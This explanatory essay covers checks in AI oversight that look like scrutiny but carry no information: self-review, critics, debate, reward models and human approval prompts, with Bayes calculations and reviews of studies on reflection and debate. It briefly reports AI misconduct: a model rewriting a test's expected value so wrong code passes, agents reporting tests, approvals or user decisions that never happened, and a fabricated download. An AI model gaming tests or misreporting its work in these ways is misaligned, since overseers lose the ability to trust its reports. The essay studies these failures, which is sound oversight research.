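# Checks That Only Look Like Checking in AI Oversight

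## What a check is and how it can be empty

AI oversight is the work of finding out whether an AI system's output is correct and within its instructions before anyone relies on it. Much of this work consists of checks. A check takes a piece of work, such as an answer, proof, program or proposed action, and returns a verdict: accept, reject, or a score that someone later turns into one of the two. People carry out some checks, but AI models carry out many others because they write text and code faster than people can read it. Some of these checks look like scrutiny but return verdicts that have almost nothing to do with the quality of the work.

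### One bug and four checks

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to make the search page of a library's website sort results under four headings. The agent writes a loop that stores each heading in a dictionary, a data structure that holds one value per key. By mistake, the loop uses the same key every time. Each heading overwrites the one before, so three of the four are lost, and the program raises no error. GitHub, the code-hosting company, described a similar real bug in the search code of the OpenLibrary project, where a reviewing model caught it. In the invented history that follows, nobody catches the bug.

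The agent begins by reviewing its own code. It writes "let me verify this", goes through the loop in words, adds a short test to confirm that a search runs without crashing, sees the test pass and declares the code correct. Self-review is meant to catch mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Anthropic's *best practices* guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, advises users to give the agent a check it can run, because otherwise it stops when the work looks done. Models also write checks used in training. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write small programs to judge solutions. The verdicts of such programs can determine which solutions are rewarded or added to the data for the next round of training.

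Much self-review happens in the reasoning transcript, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer, also called its chain of thought. Many of these models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, the attempts are scored, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Their transcripts often continue after the model has reached an answer, and the part that re-examines this first answer is called reflection. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) classify reflections by what happens to the answer. Confirmatory reflection leaves the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong, while corrective reflection turns a wrong answer into a right one. Neither term covers a reflection that spoils a right answer or replaces one wrong answer with another. The agent's review of its loop was confirmatory and left a mistake in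 place.

Next, the developer's software passes the code to a second model, which objects that the loop seems to write to a single key. The agent replies that the tests pass and the design is standard. The second model withdraws its objection, although it has run nothing and the reply did not mention the key. This is a concession, which means giving up one's own answer for another's, whether or not the argument gave a reason to.

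The second model acted as a critic, whose job is to look for faults in someone else's answer. GitHub describes this as a second opinion. Its coding agent can call a critic from a different model family after drafting a plan, after a complicated piece of coding, or after writing tests and before running them. Debate adds debaters, who argue for a position, and a judge, who gives the verdict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. In a newer variant, one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a judge weaker than both can then supply a reward accurate enough to train on.

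Now suppose the company that makes the agent collects this session for further training. A process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer, gives every step a high score. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built such graders on a large scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using 800,000 labels in which people marked single steps of mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the grader's estimate of the probability that every step is right. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the lowest step score for one grader and the last step score for another. If three steps score 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, the product is about 0.37, the minimum is 0.40 and the last score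 is 0.97. Under the last rule, a problem in the middle step affects the result only if the grader also takes it into account when scoring the final step. The choice of rule makes little difference for the library code, since no step got a low score.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers the two main uses of these models in mathematics, code and other fields. At answer time, they pick the best of several candidate solutions or steer the search for one. In training, they supply the reward. A mistaken high mark does more damage in training, because reinforcement learning will make loops like this one more likely.

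Finally the agent asks to put the change on the live website. The developer has seen dozens of such requests that afternoon and clicks "approve". Approval prompts exist to keep a person in control of actions that could do harm. Claude Code long asked users before writing files or running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several Anthropic plans now send each action to an automated classifier instead, and go back to asking the user if the classifier keeps blocking actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. Human sign-off is also common outside coding tools. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to pause high-risk operations by AI agents until a person decides whether to allow them, and to log each decision with the time and the reviewer's identity.

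The code has now passed four checks, and the search page still shows one heading out of four.

### What makes a check empty

A check is empty if its verdict would be about the same whether the work was right or wrong. For example, if a developer approves code with a faulty loop but would also have approved it with a sound one, the approval gives no information about whether the loop is correct.

Two numbers make the comparison measurable. The detection rate is the share of wrong work that a checker rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right work that it rejects. In an empty check the two are about equal. Someone who approves everything has a rate of zero on both counts. A critic that objects to everything has 100% on both and is just as empty, which is easy to forget, because objecting looks so much more like scrutiny than approving does. Anthropic warns of a mild form of this: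 a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. Yin and colleagues built the same idea into their scoring. A program that always returns the same verdict gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100, and in the terms used here their score is simply the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. (How far a verdict should move anyone's opinion also depends on how common wrong work is.)

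Both rates describe a checker applied to a particular kind of work. The agent's test would have caught a loop that crashed, so it was a real check for crashes, but it was empty for overwritten keys. Much of the confusion about whether models "can" check their work probably comes from not specifying the kind of work.

Some checks are empty by construction, and anyone who reads them can see it. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, lists examples from software tests: an assertion that is always true, a test that the system skips, a test with nothing in it, a file compared with itself. Yin and colleagues found a benchmark whose software counted skipped tests as passes. A real check can also become empty halfway through a job. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) records a case in which the model Kimi K3, working on a problem in the mechanics of materials, had a test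 with the correct expected value for a stress, but its program produced a different value. Instead of fixing the program, the model replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the wrong output. The tests then passed, although the program was still wrong.

When the checker is a neural network or a tired person, reading is not enough to tell whether the check is empty. A score of 0.95 or a click doesn't show what verdict the checker would have given a different piece of work.

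### Weak, redundant and dishonest

A check can miss a bug without being empty. Suppose the critic had tried the new search page on a few books picked at random, and all of them happened to belong under the one heading that survived. It would have wrongly reported no fault, but its verdict would still have depended on the code, since other books would have exposed the bug. This is a weak check, with a detection rate that is low but still higher than its false-alarm rate. More time or more test cases can strengthen a weak check, whereas repeating an empty one adds no evidence. A single missed bug does not show whether the check was weak or empty.

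A redundant check rightly confirms good work. If the loop had been sound, the agent's "correct" would have been true and would have changed nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) separates rechecks that find and fix an error from rechecks that find none, and treats a surplus of the latter as wasted computation. A recheck that finds no error because there is none may be wasteful, but it could still come from an excellent checker. In the transcript, it looks exactly like an empty one. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe this ambiguity for agents that test their own work. A pass is either correct or a missed error, and the agent's own record does not show which. They resolve the ambiguity by replaying the agent's commands in a fresh environment up to its first complete solution and running the official evaluator on the result.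 This establishes whether the work was right, but judging the checker also requires seeing its verdicts on work that was wrong.

An agent may also report a check that never took place. The grading rules in Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real coding sessions, cover agents that claim a test or an approval with no trace of it in the log. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty replies, and the agent wrote up a list of decisions the user had supposedly made. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gives the example of an agent that reports a successful download and hands over a file it made up. Such misconduct can be serious, but it is often easier to investigate than an empty check, because someone can search the log for the missing command. When a check is empty, no command is missing. The library agent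 wrote a test, ran it and saw it pass, so "All tests pass" was true even though it was no evidence about the headings.

### Why appearances mislead

A model can easily produce the features by which people recognise careful work. It can write "let me verify" even if nothing in the following lines bears on the answer. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for building automatic verifiers, points out that an agent can say it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, and that one has to look in the database to find out. Length is no better a guide, since a transcript can repeat the same faulty derivation three times and get the same result each time. Training does not necessarily discourage empty checks, because if the reward depends only on the final answer, a page of empty rechecking after a right answer gets the same reward as a page of real rechecking.

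The value of agreement as evidence depends on where the agreeing parties got their opinions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes three agents whose agreement added no independent evidence because all three had started from the same failed attempt. GitHub gives a related reason for taking its critic from another model family: a model that reviews its own work still has the same training data and blind spots. Disagreement can be uninformative too. The debate instructions printed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assign each debater a side and forbid it to concede, so its persistence to the last round is no sign that it has a good argument. A judge has to go by the content of the argument and look for claims it can check, such as "This line writes to the same key each time."

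A signature proves who clicked and when, but not whether that person read anything. Companies that build approval systems know this. AWS says that sending every action to a human regardless of risk leads to rubber-stamp approval, and it also warns against showing reviewers a proposed action without the reasoning and likely consequences. Anthropic tells its own users that "after the tenth approval you're not really reviewing anymore".

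The usual advice is to ask for evidence, such as the command, its output or a screenshot, instead of assurances. This helps a great deal against invented reports but less against empty checks, because a test that cannot fail also prints genuine output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sets a stricter standard. To verify a checklist item that a program rejects invalid input, the verifier should send it invalid input and watch for the rejection. Similarly, running a search that should fill all four headings, and counting them, would have exposed the library bug in a minute.

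### How researchers tell the difference

A checker can be tested this way as well as a program, most directly with planted errors, which are known faults put into the work on purpose. By giving a checker sound and faulty versions of the same code, researchers can measure both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Other methods start from what models already write. Researchers count how often reflection changes an answer in a large set of transcripts, and in which direction. They also delete or alter the passage that begins "let me verify" to see whether the answer changes. Some train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to find out whether the model had settled on its answer before the checking began.

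To test debate, experimenters use questions with known answers, vary the debaters and the rules, and compare the verdicts with the correct answers. Tiwari and colleagues stress-test automated graders by rephrasing a solution, which should leave its score unchanged, and by inserting false assumptions, which should lower it. They also train a model against the grader to see whether its scores rise while its answers stay wrong, which is a form of reward hacking. Planted faults can test human reviewers too. Anthropic had testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and recorded who approved it. Records from real use show how people and models check work outside experiments, but they usually lack an independent record of which work was right. Training experiments change what a checker is rewarded for, such as finding real errors, and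 then measure whether it finds more of them.

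## Theory: when a verdict carries information

How much an approval should raise confidence in the work depends on the checker's detection rate, its false-alarm rate, and the share of submitted work that is correct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, combines the three.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A lenient checker passes 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, so it approves 768 right answers and 150 wrong ones. About 84% of the approved answers are right. A user who had 80% confidence in an answer before the check should have 84% after an approval, which is hardly a change. A strict checker that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones approves 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its approval lifts confidence to about 97%. A checker that passes everything leaves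 it at 80%. (The pass rates here are only examples; tests with planted errors measure those of real model judges.)

In general, let p be the share of work that is wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The checker passes a share 1 − f of right work and 1 − d of wrong work, so

P(right, given approval) = (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)].

The rule is easier to use with odds: an approval multiplies the odds that the work is right by (1 − f)/(1 − d), the pass rate on right work divided by the pass rate on wrong work. In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1, and an approval multiplies them by 1.28 if it comes from the lenient checker, 9 if it comes from the strict one and 1 if it comes from the empty one. Reliably passing right work is not enough to make a checker's approvals informative. The lenient checker makes fewer mistakes on right answers than the strict one,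 yet its approvals are much weaker evidence that the work is right.

If checkers err independently, the likelihood ratios of their approvals multiply, so nine approvals from lenient checkers would provide about as much evidence as one from the strict checker. Nine readings by one model usually add less, because the model tends to miss the same errors each time.

Rejections can be informative even when approvals are not. Out of 1,000 answers, the lenient checker rejects 32 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so a rejection raises the chance of an error from 20% to 61%. A developer should therefore give its rejections much more weight than its approvals. But it rejects only 82 answers in total, so the developer mostly sees approvals.

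### Why agreement rates hide an empty check

A common way to grade a checker is to count how often its verdict matches the truth. The checker that passes everything scores 80% because 80% of the answers are right, and the lenient checker scores 82%. If the model gets 95% of its answers right instead, the checker that passes everything scores 95% and ranks above the lenient one.

| Checker | Passes right work | Passes wrong work | Confidence after approval (80% right) | Agreement (80% right) | Agreement (95% right) |
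|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 97% | 90% | 90% |
| Lenient | 96% | 75% | 84% | 82% | 92% |
| Empty | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The checkers are the same in both agreement columns and only the work differs, yet the empty checker has the best score in the second. An agreement rate therefore cannot reveal an empty check unless the share of wrong work is also reported, and even then it is more useful to report the two error rates separately. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a higher share of right answers raises the score of anyone who approves work without looking at it.

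### When careful checking pays

The same arithmetic shows what a checker learns if its reward is accuracy. Approving everything gives an accuracy of 1 − p. Careful checking gains pd from the errors it catches and loses (1 − p)f from the right work it rejects, so its advantage over approving everything is

pd − (1 − p)f.

Suppose a checker with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% reviews 10,000 pieces of work, of which 1% are wrong. It catches 90 of the 100 errors but also rejects 198 of the 9,900 sound pieces. Its accuracy is 97.9%, lower than the 99% achieved by approving everything. Its approvals are still very good evidence that work is sound, since about 1 in 970 approved pieces is wrong, compared with 1 in 100 before the check.

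The loss comes from the rejections, because only 31% of the 288 pieces that the careful checker rejects are wrong. A checker scored on each verdict separately would therefore do better by approving even the suspicious pieces, and one trained for accuracy on this stream will tend to learn to do that. If examining the pieces also uses time or tokens, training gives the checker no incentive to examine them.

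Careful checking beats approving everything once the share of wrong work, p, exceeds f/(d + f), which is about 2.2% here. With 10% of the work wrong, it gains 7.2 points. Trainers can raise the share by planting errors. They can also penalise misses more heavily. At the original 1%, careful checking comes out ahead once the penalty for a missed error is more than 2.2 times the penalty for a false alarm. A third option is to score the checker on right and wrong work separately and average the two results. Its advantage over approving everything is then (d − f)/2, which is positive whenever its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate, however rare errors are. None of this removes the false alarms. When errors are rare in real use, most rejections will still be of sound work, and someone has to deal with them.

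Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met a related difficulty in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* when they trained models to state how confident they were in their answers. The reward favoured high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. On an ordinary sample of questions, the models were so often both right and fully confident that the rewards hardly varied and training struggled to converge. Training worked much better on harder questions, where accuracy was close to 50%.

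### Reflection needs only a verifier that beats chance

So far, we have only considered how a user can use the verdict to decide how much to trust a finished answer. A reasoning model can also act on the verdict by discarding a rejected step and trying again. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia et al., 2025) proves when retrying makes the final answer more accurate.

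In Yu and colleagues' deliberately simple account of reasoning, a problem takes n steps, and each accepted step brings the answer one step closer. As long as every accepted step has been right, the model proposes another right step with probability μ. A single accepted wrong step makes a right answer impossible, so without checking, the chance of a right answer is μⁿ. With checking, a verifier accepts or rejects each proposed step, and after a rejection the model tries again from the same point until one is accepted. The verifier rejects right steps at a rate e− (the false-alarm rate f above) and accepts wrong steps at a rate e+ (1 − d above).

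With unlimited retries, checking improves accuracy if and only if e− + e+ is less than 1. It changes nothing if the sum is exactly 1 and reduces accuracy if the sum is more than 1. Since e+ is 1 − d, the condition is equivalent to d > f, so even a weak verifier is enough if it rejects wrong steps more often than right ones.

The link with Bayes' rule is closer than a shared condition. Retrying until the verifier accepts means that the step which finally goes through is a random draw from the accepted steps. The chance that it is right is

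μ(1 − e−) / [μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+],

which is the formula for confidence after an approval, with μ in place of 1 − p. Reflection turns the reader's gain in confidence into a gain in accuracy, and over many steps the gain compounds. With right steps 80% of the time and ten steps to go, a model without a verifier reaches the right answer 11% of the time. The lenient checker from the earlier example raises this to 17%, and the strict one to 76%. An empty checker leaves it at 11%, though one that rejects half of all steps at random also doubles the number of attempts.

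The better-than-chance condition is easy to meet because it assumes unlimited retries with the same chance of success each time. In practice retries are limited, and a step is probably hard for a model that has already failed at it twice. Yu and colleagues therefore also treat the case in which the combined chance of proposing a right step and having the verifier accept it falls with each attempt. They derive a much stricter condition that still guarantees an improvement. Suppose μ is 80% at first, the combined chance falls by at most a tenth from one attempt to the next, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong steps. The guarantee then holds only if the verifier rejects fewer than about 16% of right steps on the first attempt. If the chances did not change between retries, any rejection rate below 90% would be enough. The stricter condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a verifier that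 fails it may still help.

The theory also covers a search that goes back to earlier steps after repeated rejections. On long problems, this beats simple retrying if the verifier rejects steps more often after an earlier error than from a sound position, and if the search allows enough attempts at each point. In tests on very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, going back helped with Sudoku but not with multiplication. A wrong entry in Sudoku tends to produce a visible clash, whereas an error in long multiplication leaves an ordinary-looking number.

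Retries also affect what verifiers learn in training. The expected number of attempts per step is 1 divided by the share of proposals that the verifier accepts, so rejecting right steps makes solutions longer and accepting wrong ones makes them shorter. When Yu and colleagues trained their small models with reinforcement learning on multiplication, rewarding only right final answers, the verifiers rejected fewer right steps and accepted more wrong ones. Accuracy rose on problems like those in training, but the verifiers had mainly become more willing to approve. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of steps in each training attempt, which false alarms use up. This effect is separate from the lost accuracy in the earlier calculation, but both favor approving more steps. Whether large language models respond the same way is an open question that experiments on such small models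 cannot settle.

### Why debate can leave correctness where it was

In a debate among several models, each model checks its answer against the others'. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this checking does not make any of them more likely to be right on average.

Each agent's belief can be represented as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent picks a colour with probability equal to that colour's share of the urn. Formally, the numbers of balls are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. In each round, all agents answer at the same time. Each agent then adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it can see, including its own.

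Suppose five identical agents each start with ten balls, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one. On average, three of their five answers are right, so after an agent adds one ball for each answer, it has nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. Five right answers would raise the share to 73%, and a single right answer would lower it to 47%, but the average over all possible rounds is exactly 60%. More generally, if an urn has A balls with a share p for the right answer, and the agent sees n answers that are each right with probability p, the expected new share is (pA + pn)/(A + n), which is p. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale because the expected next value is always the present one, whatever has happened so far. In this model, debate can move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but the average effect is zero.

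A vote among the same agents does help. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. In the urn model, voting after one round of debate lowers this to 67.5%, because the same lucky or unlucky set of answers has influenced all five agents. This is why Choi and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of multi-agent debate to the vote at the end.

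The proof assumes a symmetry condition, which is that each agent's belief must equal the average belief of the agents it sees, itself included. Identical agents who all see one another satisfy it. So does a single agent who sees only its own previous answer, so the theorem is also relevant to self-review. If re-reading an answer only adds another ball of the same colour, it makes the model surer but no more likely to be right. The condition can fail when agents see only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where each sees only its immediate neighbours and itself. After one round their beliefs can differ, and the middle agent's expected belief then no longer stays constant. But it may fall as easily as rise, so breaking the symmetry is not enough to make debate useful.

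A stronger assumption is that the agents, which update by Bayes' rule, learn how often each answer comes up, not which answer is true. By contrast, a juror who starts undecided between two answers, and knows that five independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time, should become 77% confident in an answer that four of the five support, while the urn in the example would go from 60% to 67%. The content of an argument also doesn't matter in the urn model, since a proof and a guess each add one ball. The theorem therefore shows what follows if models treat debate as a count of opinions, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

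When an answer is right, the strict checker raises an observer's confidence in it from 80% to about 91% on average, counting its occasional false alarms. An empty check leaves that confidence unchanged on average. A round of debate in the urn model likewise leaves an agent's belief in the right answer unchanged on average.

Choi and colleagues' measurements only partly fit the theorem. They tracked the average accuracy of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, over five rounds. Accuracy stayed at 80.2% on professional medicine questions, but fell from 77% to 73% on school mathematics and from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The drop in formal logic looks more like a drift away from the truth than a fair game, although Choi and colleagues call the curves essentially flat. In a separate test on formal logic, where agents saw only some of the others, they ran each next round five times,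 and the average accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of its value before the round.

### What could make debate drift towards the truth

Choi and colleagues tested an artificial remedy in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% without it. No real system can do this, because it requires knowing the answer in advance, but the result shows how much a bias towards the truth would help. Researchers responding to the theorem look for such a bias in information that the agents actually have.

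Stated confidence is one candidate. In Zhu and colleagues' version, each answer has a confidence between 0 and 1, and the other agents add that fraction of a ball instead of a whole one. Suppose the urn again has six right balls out of ten, and a round produces three right answers and two wrong ones. If the right answers have a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.5, the right share rises from 60% to about 64%. If the confidences are swapped, it falls to about 56%. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average as long as confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This is the Bayes condition again, since a signal helps only if it differs between right and wrong work.

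Models do not meet this condition automatically. Zhu and colleagues measured how often a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 50%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58% before training and 75% after. When they then trained the agents to use one another's confidence, the agents stopped discussing the other answers and only gave a final one. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think", but agents can write these, like "let me verify", without doing what the words suggest. They also tried starting the debate with more varied answers, which raised the chance that at least one of Qwen2.5-7B's five opening answers was right from 79% to 91%. In their theory, though, this improves only the starting position, and the debate itself remains neutral between right and wrong answers.

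Another reply comes from *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), which contrasts the martingale theorem with a 2025 result by Hu and colleagues. In that result, debate improves on the first majority vote if at least one opening answer fits the truth better than it fits any alternative, and some technical conditions hold. Here good answers carry more weight than bad ones, whereas in the urn every answer counts the same. The paper applies this idea to a system where a leader answers alone and consults other agents, one at a time, only when it is unsure. Information flows only to the leader, so the symmetry condition generally fails.

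The proof that this improves accuracy needs three further assumptions about cases where the leader is unsure. There must be at least a fixed probability that a consulted agent has a sound answer. Seeing that answer must make the leader more likely to be right by at least a fixed amount. If no consulted agent has a sound answer, the consultation must do no harm on average. For example, if the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, finds a sound answer for half of those, and becomes 20 percentage points more likely to be right when it does, overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points. The result depends heavily on the no-harm assumption. A leader that concedes to everybody will benefit from sound advice but also adopt bad advice. The proof assumes that adopting bad advice does not lower its accuracy on average, which an experimenter would have to test separately.

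*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement more exactly. Debate can beat voting when the majority has picked a wrong answer but someone has proposed a right one. The net gain is the share of questions where debate corrects such a majority, plus the share where it finds a right answer nobody had proposed, minus the share where it overturns a right majority. Suppose the majority is right on 70% of questions, and on another 15% it is wrong but someone has proposed the right answer. A debate that corrects 40% of those wrong majorities, finds no new right answers and overturns 5% of the right majorities gains 2.5 percentage points. If it overturns 10%, it loses one point. This has the same form as pd − (1 − p)f, which subtracts good work spoiled from errors repaired.

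To explain how a rescue happens, Zhao and colleagues add balls to the urn to represent evidence from checking the proposals. Belief in the right answer rises only if its share of this evidence is larger than its current share of belief. That rise may not be enough to make it the final answer. If one agent is right, three agree on the same wrong answer and the model has no initial leaning, the right answer wins only if the evidence favours it by more than two balls.

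Newer models may do some of this without special training. Under the same debate procedure, Zhao and colleagues found no upward drift in Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain over voting in Qwen3-4B. To find the cause, they changed only the messages from other agents, keeping the question, the proposals and the model's first answer fixed. Three short messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from about 33% to 66% in Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B. A model that follows whatever its peers repeat would have improved too, so this does not show that the models weighed the evidence. Zhao and colleagues also showed the same models right and wrong arguments of equal length, with every mention of the answer removed. On both sets of questions, both models favoured the right answer more after reading the right arguments than after reading the wrong ones. The content of the arguments therefore had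 an effect of its own, which the urn model leaves out.

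## Counting what self-checks change in reasoning transcripts

A reasoning model re-examines its answer in writing, so anyone who has the transcript can count how often this changes the answer. Kang and colleagues did this for eight models and found that the answer hardly ever changed. This is weaker evidence that most self-checking is for show than it first appears, because many of the answers may have had no mistake to find.

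### Over 90% of reflections confirm

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 transcripts from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The easiest set was Math500, where the best models score above 95%, and the hardest were the 2024 and 2025 exams from AIME, an American school competition. A separate language model read each transcript with its lines numbered and listed every line that gave an answer to the question. It was instructed to convert each answer to the required form but not to judge it. A simple program then compared these answers with the correct one. Human reviewers examined 426 of the listed answers and accepted 94% of them.

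The text between one listed answer and the next counted as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and in most cases under 2% were corrective. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens (the word fragments models write in) and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

An excellent checker could produce a similar count. Suppose a model writes 1,000 transcripts, its first answer is right in 800 of them, and each transcript states an answer five times. The four statements after the first are reflections, so there are 4,000 in total. If the model corrected all 200 wrong answers at the first opportunity, 200 reflections (5%) would be corrective and the other 3,800 (95%) would confirm a right answer. The real models fall short of this perfect checking, but the 90% figure alone is almost no evidence of how well they check.

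### How many wrong first answers end up right

A more useful figure is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects. Kang and colleagues do not report it, but their tables of first-answer and final accuracy allow an estimate. Qwen3-8B, for example, was right 81.2% of the time at first and 84.7% at the end, so reflection removed 3.5 of 18.8 points of error, or 19%. The true share is at least that high, because the 3.5 points are what remains after subtracting right answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

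| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Errors removed, all sets | Errors removed, AIME | Errors removed, Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 5% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 7% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 7% | 34% |
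| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 9% | 33% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 6% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 3% | 67% |

Reflection removed between about a third and two thirds of errors on the easy problems, but fewer than one in ten on the hard ones. This complicates Kang and colleagues' conclusion that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty, which they based on models reflecting more on easy problems than on hard ones (Magistral stated an answer 9.3 times per transcript on Math500 and about 4 times on AIME). Errors on easy problems are probably more often slips that a second look can catch, whereas a model that has misunderstood an AIME problem is likely to misunderstand it again.

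Some of the apparent success on Math500 may come from extraction errors. If the extracting model mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, the reasoning model appears to have corrected a wrong first answer. The reviewers rejected about 6% of listed answers, and only 5% to 16% of first answers on Math500 were wrong, so a few such mistakes could matter a lot.

An experiment in the same paper provides a cross-check. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them, and ended the reasoning at the first one. This reduced token use by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflection therefore removed 3.8 of 19.1 percentage points of error, or 20%, which agrees well with the count. On Math500, the error rate was 5.6% when the reasoning stopped early and 2.6% when it did not, so reflection removed more than half of the errors. The two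 methods agree less well on AIME, where the experiment gives about 18% and the count gives 7%. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it reached an answer.

Kang and colleagues recommend the version that uses a second small model to predict which problems will benefit from reflection, and lets those run to the third answer. It used 24.5% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell to 81.8%. They present this as a modest loss, but errors rose from 15.3% to 18.2% of answers, an increase of almost a fifth. Whether the token savings justify the extra errors depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

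The small gain in accuracy also reflects how few errors were left to fix. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) separates the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs, from the harm rate, the share of right answers that it damages. If a model is right 90% of the time, a harm rate of 2% cancels a recovery rate of 18%. As first answers improve, self-checking needs a lower harm rate to avoid reducing accuracy.

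### What models learn from transcripts full of reflection

Training on long, reflective transcripts improves models more than one would expect if reflection corrects so little. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues cut transcripts at each answer from the first to the sixth and trained two small models on each version. Each version had 28 million tokens in total, so the one with the most reflection covered about half as many problems as the one with the least (3,405 against 6,754).

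Models trained on the most reflective transcripts, written by Qwen3-8B, scored about 4 points higher on average. Better first answers contributed 3.75 points, and correction after the first answer contributed only 0.3, although the models wrote over 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem. With transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers contributed 2.65 points and later correction 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking shows the model being trained several ways to solve the same problem.

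These transcripts were poorly suited to teaching correction, since every one ended with the right answer and had stated it more than six times. In a follow-up, Kang and colleagues used about 6,000 problems for which they had both a transcript that corrected a mistake and one that only confirmed right answers. They varied the share of correcting transcripts in the training data from none to all. The chance that a model would follow a wrong answer with a right one did not improve, staying between 5.0% and 5.9% for one model and between 3.6% and 4.6% for the other. One possible reason is that a transcript with a correction also contains the mistake, and a model that learns by imitation may pick up both.

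Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues compared two published models with their versions from before this training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3. So training made these models better at solving problems but hardly better at checking their solutions.

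### Noticing an error and explaining it

Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish reflection in which the model repeats a sum from reflection in which it works out why its method failed. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 into seventeen categories. People labelled 9,841 steps and a language model labelled the rest. Most of the reflection was what they call self-monitoring, or looking back over the work for errors. Steps in which the model identified the cause of a failure, or changed its strategy because of it, were much rarer.

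In one of the rare cases, DeepSeek-R1 found that its triangle had an area of 81, although the problem gave an area of 288 for one part of the triangle. It traced the error to coordinates it had taken from the code for the diagram, which was not to scale, and started again without them. In many other transcripts, the model started again without finding the cause of the error, so it could repeat the mistake.

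Chen and colleagues also examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, another open reasoning model, carried out after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to the answer's format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures for a later version of DeepSeek-R1 are more encouraging, implying that checks removed 14% of errors. Formatting is unlikely to explain the 14%, because Kang and colleagues put answers into a standard form before comparing them. The two groups tested different versions of the model and may also have placed the start of checking at different points.

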